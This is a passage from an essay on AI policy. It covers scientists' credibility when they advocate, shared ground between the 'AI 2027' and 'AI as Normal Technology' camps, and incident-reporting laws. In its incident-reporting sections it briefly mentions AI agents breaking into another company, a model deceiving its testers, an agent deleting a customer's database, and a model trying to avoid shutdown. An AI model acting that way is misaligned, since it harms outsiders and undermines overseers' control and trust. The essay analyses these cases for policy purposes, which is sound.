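The changes are in points on an eight-point scale, compared with giving information only. An asterisk marks statistically significant changes. Only one of the eight recommendations significantly lowered Dr Wilson's credibility, while three raised it. About 200 people read each version, so the researchers could have missed a loss of less than about a quarter of a point.

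People who read the call for compulsory flu shots thought Dr Wilson was less interested in informing and serving the public, and more driven by politics. Readers on every topic thought he was trying harder to persuade them when he recommended a law. But on flu and climate change, people who thought he wanted to persuade them tended to find him more credible. Beall and colleagues found little sign that readers' political ideology changed the results, so it is unlikely that a large loss of trust among conservatives was hidden by a gain among liberals.

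Other studies are broadly consistent with this. *Narratives of hope and concern?* (van Eck and van der Meer, 2025) reviews earlier research on climate scientists who take a position. In one study, scientists lost credibility for advocating nuclear energy but not for other policies. In another, advocacy did not reduce trust but did affect how objective the scientists seemed. Scientists' reputations also suffered when they presented policy conclusions as imperatives.

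Van Eck and van der Meer showed 882 Americans a blog post by a fictional climate scientist, Professor Wilson. Depending on the version, he was optimistic, pessimistic or neutral about the future, and either described a heatwave his family had lived through or gave only facts. Neither the emotion nor the personal story significantly reduced his credibility.

An AI panel could therefore probably recommend something popular, such as safety testing before release, without losing much public trust, but it would risk more by demanding an unpopular measure. However, participants in the experiments read only one short text by one scientist, with nobody arguing against it. A panel also needs the trust of governments, which have their own interests and can withdraw their support. We cannot infer from these experiments whether China would keep nominating advisers to the safety report if Bengio and his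 colleagues recommended a limit on training runs.

### When more science does not settle the argument

Even a panel that everyone trusts may not resolve a dispute. Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, argued in *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* (2004) that when people disagree about values, more research can deepen the disagreement. Scientists in different fields can describe a complicated world accurately in ways that favour different policies, so each side can find facts that suit it. In one of his examples, ecologists and molecular biologists tended to see the evidence differently in a dispute over whether genes from engineered maize had spread to traditional varieties in Mexico. Sarewitz wanted people to argue about their values openly and choose a goal through politics before asking scientists how to reach it.

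The AI panels' findings are easy to use in this way. Someone who wants a slowdown can quote the UN panel's conclusion that nobody has reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI, and an opponent can quote its conclusion that there is little evidence that existing governance measures work. Both would be quoting accurately, and neither would have to admit whether they care more about avoiding a catastrophe or keeping an American lead.

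Sarewitz's claim that research makes disputes worse is probably too strong when applied to the general public. Messages about the scientific consensus on climate change did not polarize people, but they added little support for action. This fits the weaker claim that facts alone do not produce agreement on a remedy.

How far the argument applies also depends on what people disagree about. The political scientist Roger Pielke illustrates this in *The Honest Broker* (2007) by comparing a tornado with abortion. People in the path of a tornado all want to survive, so they can decide what to do once they know where it is heading. People who disagree about abortion want different things, and more information will not resolve their disagreement.

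The dispute over AI is partly about facts and partly about values. Almost nobody wants humanity to lose control of AI, and Amodei and the supporters of an international halt disagree largely about how hard it is to make AI safe. Research could bring them closer on that question, but it could not settle questions of value, such as how much surveillance to accept.

### Setting out the options

As Beall and colleagues summarise Pielke's framework, a "pure scientist" supplies facts, an "issue advocate" argues for a particular solution, and an "honest broker" presents a range of possible solutions. Pielke wants more scientists to act as honest brokers, who widen policymakers' choices. He also warns that scientists who claim to offer only facts may be promoting a policy without admitting it.

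The UN panel has done a little of this. It compares four ways of releasing an AI model, from keeping it proprietary to developing it openly, by how much control outsiders gain and how well the developer can prevent misuse. Keeping a model proprietary gives outsiders no control and gives the developer the most power to prevent misuse, though the panel considers even that power insufficient. A government can use this comparison whether it cares more about outsiders' control or about preventing misuse.

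The panel could do the same for laws. It found more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding legislation to voluntary codes, but little evidence of how well they work. It plans a separate brief on the subject, which could be more useful than another description of the danger because people also disagree about how well the remedies would work.

If a panel persuaded Ann, Ben and Cat, from the first section's example, that the chance of harm is 5%, Cat would join Ann in backing the costly remedy, expecting a net gain of 0.5. Ben would oppose it more strongly than before, expecting a net loss of 1.5. If the panel instead persuaded all three that the costly remedy would remove 30% of the risk, Ben would join Ann, expecting a net gain of 1, and Cat would still oppose it. If it persuaded them of both figures, all three would reject the costly remedy, expecting a net loss of 0.5, and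 accept the mild one, expecting a net gain of 0.45. The panel could bring about this agreement without recommending either remedy.

An honest broker still has to decide which options to include. A panel that compared only testing and disclosure would make them look like the natural choices, while one that included a decades-long halt might make a licensing law look moderate. Either panel would also have to assess remedies that some governments had already adopted or rejected, and the fight over the Kyoto paragraph shows how governments may react. The AI panels could publish such an assessment without anyone's approval. But the UN General Assembly may reconsider the UN panel's terms of reference in the session beginning in September 2027, which would give governments a chance to weaken a panel that had judged their policies harshly.

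## Agreeing on AI policy while disagreeing about the danger

Some AI researchers disagree about whether AI could overpower humanity in the next decade or so, but want several of the same laws. In the climate surveys, by contrast, most people accepted the danger and disagreed about the carbon tax.

### Two forecasts from April 2025

The scenario "AI 2027" and the essay "AI as Normal Technology" appeared in the same month. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project helped write the scenario. They expect AI systems to take over AI research and each generation to quickly build a more capable one, until the process produces superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's July 2026 plan, *AI 2040*, restates their view that the race between companies would lead to "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power".

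Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor presented the other view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, rather than something like a separate species. A normal technology can still be important, and they put electricity and the internet in the same category.

In the conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) gave reasons to expect AI's effects to be gradual. Researchers improve the methods, companies turn them into products, some people adopt them early, and then whole organisations change how they work. That last stage takes decades. Factory owners who only replaced steam power with electricity, for example, were disappointed, and it took 40 years to work out how to reorganise factories around electricity. Some obstacles also lie outside the laboratory.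 However clever an AI system is, a new medicine still needs clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argued that it was hard to find a middle ground between the two views. But that July, Kapoor and Larsen had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who also attended, drafted a joint article, which both sides revised. The resulting article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), listed 11 points on which they all agreed.

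Five of the points were forecasts. Both sides thought AI would behave like a normal technology until someone built "strong AGI", AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, the world would not be normal at all. So they disagreed mainly about whether and when it would arrive. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years.

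### The policies both sides accept

The other six points were mostly about policy. Both sides would require frontier developers to disclose their safety measures and have independent auditors test models during and after training. They want stronger protection for whistleblowers and legal protection for independent safety researchers. They also want governments to hire people who understand AI well enough to evaluate it. California had just put some of these measures into law in SB 53.

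They also agreed that current AI systems should not control things like nuclear weapons, data centres and government decisions. They welcomed the gradual spread of AI through the economy, partly because defenders could use it against cyberattacks. They wanted governments to watch for any company that was secretly using AI to make rapid progress in AI.

On several of these policies, the two sides gave different reasons.

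| Policy | The "AI 2027" authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Build safeguards that work even if AI has the wrong goals | Useful for weaker AI, but likely to fail against superhuman AI | Useful for managing AI's effects in general |
| Keep AI from controlling critical systems | Nobody can yet show that AI deserves such trust, though someone may later | Controlling AI should remain people's work |
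| Prevent secret, rapid progress in AI | It could lead to superintelligence | Outside obstacles will probably prevent superintelligence, but this forecast could be wrong |

Neither side had to give up much to sign the list. In their article for the online magazine Asterisk, the two sides wrote that transparency would be useful even if AI never automated AI research. That makes the agreement sturdier, but it also means the list left out anything one side wanted and the other opposed.

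### What they still dispute

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, two of which matter especially for policy. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can manage the risk by controlling AI systems, even without knowing how to give them the right goals. They would also give "speculative" risks a lower priority. The AI Futures Project rejects both because it expects controls to fail against superhuman AI and expects the speculative risks to arrive soon.

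Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see no need for drastic measures and oppose policies that limit who may develop or release powerful models. They would rather make society better at withstanding misuse and accidents. Restricting AI to a few companies gives them a great deal of power for little gain in safety if AI is a normal technology, but leaving it open to everyone could be fatal if superintelligence is a few years away.

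The AI Futures Project called for stronger measures in 2026, when *AI 2040* recommended delaying superintelligence until 2040. Then in August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) offered tentative ideas in *How to pace the US frontier* for slowing AI through American law alone. They argued that this would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from or steal.

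Between April and November 2025, the three authors moved their median dates for strong AGI two to four years later. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved forecasts for a related milestone earlier. That milestone is the point at which a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again.

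Both sides had expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science on its own in early 2029. Events had disproved that forecast by September 2026, when AI was solving major problems in mathematics. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that "the wild prophecies have come true". He recalled that 20 years earlier, even his most sceptical colleagues would have named AI agents breaking out of containment and AI solving famous mathematical problems as signs that it was time to panic.

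Narayanan has held to his view, but in *What will be left for us to work on?* he said the framework was correct "unless and until" something like self-improving AI caused a sharp break with the past. As evidence, he could point to his team's finding that AI agents' reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points over about two years in which they became much more accurate. An agent that succeeds at 70% of tasks is useful if it always succeeds at the same ones, but much less useful if it might fail at any of them.

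### A limit on AI that builds AI

In September 2026, Narayanan responded to a chart from Anthropic that showed how much of its own work the company had automated. He denied that an intelligence explosion was close, noting that many companies already had AI write nearly all their code and still needed software engineers. But he also argued that a "closed-loop process", in which AI improves itself without human involvement, was a better target for regulation than the amount of computation used in training.

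His reason was that full self-improvement could remove the points where people can intervene. He argued that people can stay in control without checking every task, as long as the process has enough of these points. He was not arguing that superintelligence would follow. Lifland does fear superintelligence, and he also wants to limit self-improvement. He called Amodei's proposed waiting period "promising" but too short.

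People with very different forecasts could agree on a ban on fully automated AI research, because it would have little effect until such research became possible. Suppose the ban would then do 5 units of good and 2 units of harm. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance of reaching that point expects 4.5 units of good and 1.8 of harm. Someone who puts the chance at 10% expects 0.5 and 0.2. Both should support the ban, because a lower chance reduces the good and the harm by the same proportion. They only have to agree that automated research would be dangerous if it happened.

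Inspections are an exception, since the government would have to pay for them from the start. If they cost 0.4, the first person would still support the ban, but the second would now expect a net loss of 0.1.

The two sides would also have to decide where to draw the line. Narayanan pointed out in his talk that "AI that builds its successor" could describe a decades-old kind of program that tests many small adjustments and keeps the ones that work. It could also describe a system that replaces the creativity of the world's AI researchers. Lifland would presumably draw the line much earlier than Narayanan, and each would have good reasons that the other did not share.

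### Incompletely theorized agreements

Lawyers call agreements like these "incompletely theorized", meaning that people agree on a course of action but hold different reasons for it. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, used the term to explain how people who disagree about fundamental principles can still settle legal cases. They agree on the result and on a fairly narrow reason for it, and leave the deeper question alone. If they get stuck on an abstraction, they move to something more specific.

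People can also agree on an abstraction and differ over the details. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, writes in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007) that agreement on a phrase such as "freedom of speech" helps people write a constitution, while agreement on particular practices helps them live under it.

In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Stix and Maas applied the idea to AI. They wanted to bring together people worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and people worried about far more powerful AI in the future. They thought such an agreement suited urgent problems where the underlying disagreement was unlikely to end soon. If the two groups quarrelled in public, policymakers might treat them as competing interest groups and listen to neither. The quarrel over the pause letter two years later looked much like this.

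Stix and Maas suggested four subjects on which the groups could cooperate:

- Researchers could agree to consider possible misuse before publishing. Some would do so because criminals might exploit the work, and others because openly published advances might eventually be catastrophic.
- Both groups could support limits on military AI, where activists and lawyers had already worked with organisations concerned about the long term, such as the Future of Life Institute.
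- Both could oppose AI-generated disinformation, since a society needs reliable information to deal with any problem.
- Both could support limits on systems that shape what people see and believe. One group worries about surveillance and manipulation by companies, and the other that someone might use such systems to impose one set of values permanently.

They also cited a Cold War success, in which technical and social scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems largely agreed on specific policy goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. Nanotechnology researchers had done worse. A public argument between two prominent scientists in 2003 reduced the field to a caricature, and the community missed a chance to promote responsible development together.

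### Three reasons to report the same incident

People who disagree about the danger of AI may still support the same law, such as one that requires AI companies to report serious incidents. A safety researcher may support it because small failures in today's agents can warn of worse ones in stronger systems. Someone who thinks of AI as a normal technology may want the reports to find out where it is safe to use, just as engineers study any machine's failures. A campaigner against discrimination may want a public record that people can use to hold companies responsible.

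All three would want OpenAI to report that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The safety researcher would see a failure of human control, the engineer a failure of security, and the campaigner a company that had harmed an outsider. But legislators have to define "incident", and the supporters would disagree about whether other cases should count.

| Event | Safety researcher | Engineer | Campaigner |
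|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into another company | Report it | Report it | Report it |
| A model deceives its testers, harming nobody | Report it | Useful, but less urgent | Low priority |
| An agent deletes a customer's database | Useful if it ignored instructions | Report it | Report it if the public suffers |
| A hiring tool rejects qualified women | Low priority | Report it | Report it |

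The three supporters could solve this by agreeing to a law that covers all four events, with each accepting some reports they care little about. The law would be broader than any of them needed, but reports take little enough effort that this would be tolerable. If they instead defined an incident as something all three considered important, they would leave out the deceptive model, which might be the most informative case. SB 53 has a similar gap because it did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face.

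### What could go wrong with such agreements

People with different diagnoses may be able to agree only on modest measures. In the first section's example, Ann, Ben and Cat all backed the mild remedy, though Ann thought it left most of the risk in place. The AI Futures Project is in a similar position to Ann's. Larsen and a colleague think even the year's delay they propose is "most likely insufficient to prevent AI takeover", and nothing on the joint list would delay AI at all. Narayanan's support for regulating closed-loop research is the main sign so far that people can agree on more demanding measures, though he has not endorsed a particular law.

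Stix and Maas acknowledged that an agreement might also break without warning, because people who never discussed their reasons do not know when those reasons will lead them to support different policies. For example, *AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's diagnosis but says their policy conclusions may be right, because the West must keep control of AI and not slow its defences while its adversaries advance. Someone with this view might stop supporting public reports on AI research if Chinese companies began to learn from them, while Narayanan and Kapoor would have no similar reason to stop.

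The call to "pace the frontier" has an even odder mix of supporters. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, argues that slowing AI down would make its development smoother and so ultimately faster. Someone who wants superintelligence delayed until 2040 can use the same slogan. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes a "fragile consensus" on a policy that nobody has properly defined. He points out that people who like the idea would find it much harder to defend any of the mechanisms for carrying it out.

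In Sunstein's terms, people who agree only on a vague principle have agreed on an abstraction but not on a practice. Stix and Maas considered this the worst outcome, because it produces no policy and also discourages people from discussing their differences. They advised keeping agreements close to specific measures. "Companies should develop AI responsibly" would be too vague, whereas a requirement to pass named safety tests would be specific enough.

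Even a specific agreement can put off a decision that someone eventually has to make. Suppose an auditor finds that a new model has tried to avoid shutdown. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted the audit, and so did "AI 2027", but the joint list does not settle whether the company should stop training. Legislators who have required audits may also believe they have dealt with the danger and lose interest in anything stronger. Stix and Maas raised a similar worry, that settling early on one policy could end a conversation that would have led both groups to a better policy.

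The AI Futures Project's preferred remedies have changed a great deal, but it has not abandoned the milder ones. It has kept asking for a slowdown, and in December 2026 Lifland still supported mandatory testing, the disclosure of serious incidents and outside evaluators inside companies.

### Remedies that produce evidence

Audits and incident reports can also help settle the argument about the danger. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), Larsen and Dean proposed that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power on research to make AI more capable and 4% on other research, including safety. Someone who expects slow progress could support these disclosures, because they would help show whether automated research was speeding AI up.

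Larsen and Dean would then cap the share that goes to capabilities research. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. Someone who does not expect an intelligence explosion has little reason to accept the cap, even if they supported the disclosures.

Evidence narrows a disagreement only if the two sides expected different things. Both groups predicted that AI would soon reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks, so high scores cannot show which group is right. They said in their joint article that they were working on measures that could. Suppose one person thinks there is an 80% chance that automated research will cause rapid acceleration, and another thinks there is a 10% chance. They agree that a certain measure of research speed has a 90% chance of crossing a threshold within two years if acceleration is coming,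 and a 20% chance if it is not.

| | Believer | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 10% | 70 points |
| If the measure crosses the threshold | 95% | 33% | 61 points |
| If it does not | 33% | 1% | 32 points |

Either result would bring them closer, but they would still disagree. The example is optimistic, since the participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration expected one of their best questions to narrow their disagreement by much less. But the sceptic who moves from 10% to 33% might accept a remedy that once seemed too expensive.

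The two people would need to write down the threshold in advance. Aaronson complains that sceptics respond to each advance by saying that nobody had doubted it, then name another that would change their minds. Narayanan could answer that enthusiasts do something similar, since many expected AI-written code to make software engineers obsolete and it did not. Both have a point, because Aaronson's examples are about what AI can do, while Narayanan's are about how much the economy changes as a result.

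Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, similarly distinguishes the direction in which AI is heading from how fast and how far it will go. People who agree on the direction can wait for measurements of the speed. For example, they could write a law whose stricter rules apply only after auditors confirm that AI is doing most of a company's research. Sceptics would expect the stricter rules to stay unused, and believers would not have to win a new vote during an emergency.

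### Which remedies people can share

How far a remedy can attract people with different diagnoses depends on what they have to believe before it seems worth the cost.

| Remedy | What a supporter has to believe |
|---|---|
| Incident reports, audits and whistleblower protection | AI sometimes fails, and companies may hide it |
| Government experts who can test models | Officials need their own information |
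| Keeping AI from controlling critical systems | Today's AI is not reliable enough |
| A limit on AI research without human oversight | Such research would be dangerous if it became possible |
| A cap on computing power for capabilities research | Rapid acceleration is likely soon, and a delay would help |
| Delaying superintelligence until 2040 | Superintelligence is feasible, and making it safe will take many years |
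| Letting anyone develop and release powerful models | Society can withstand the misuse and accidents that follow |

The last remedy depends on a judgment about the danger as much as the previous two do, although its supporters believe the danger is smaller. Doing nothing also depends on such a judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor recognised this when they made reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right.

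A package can also combine remedies of both kinds. *AI 2040*, a plan by the AI Futures Project, would make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Narayanan and Kapoor might well like those parts, since they worry about concentrating power in a few companies. They would probably reject the delay, which the AI Futures Project considers the point of the plan.
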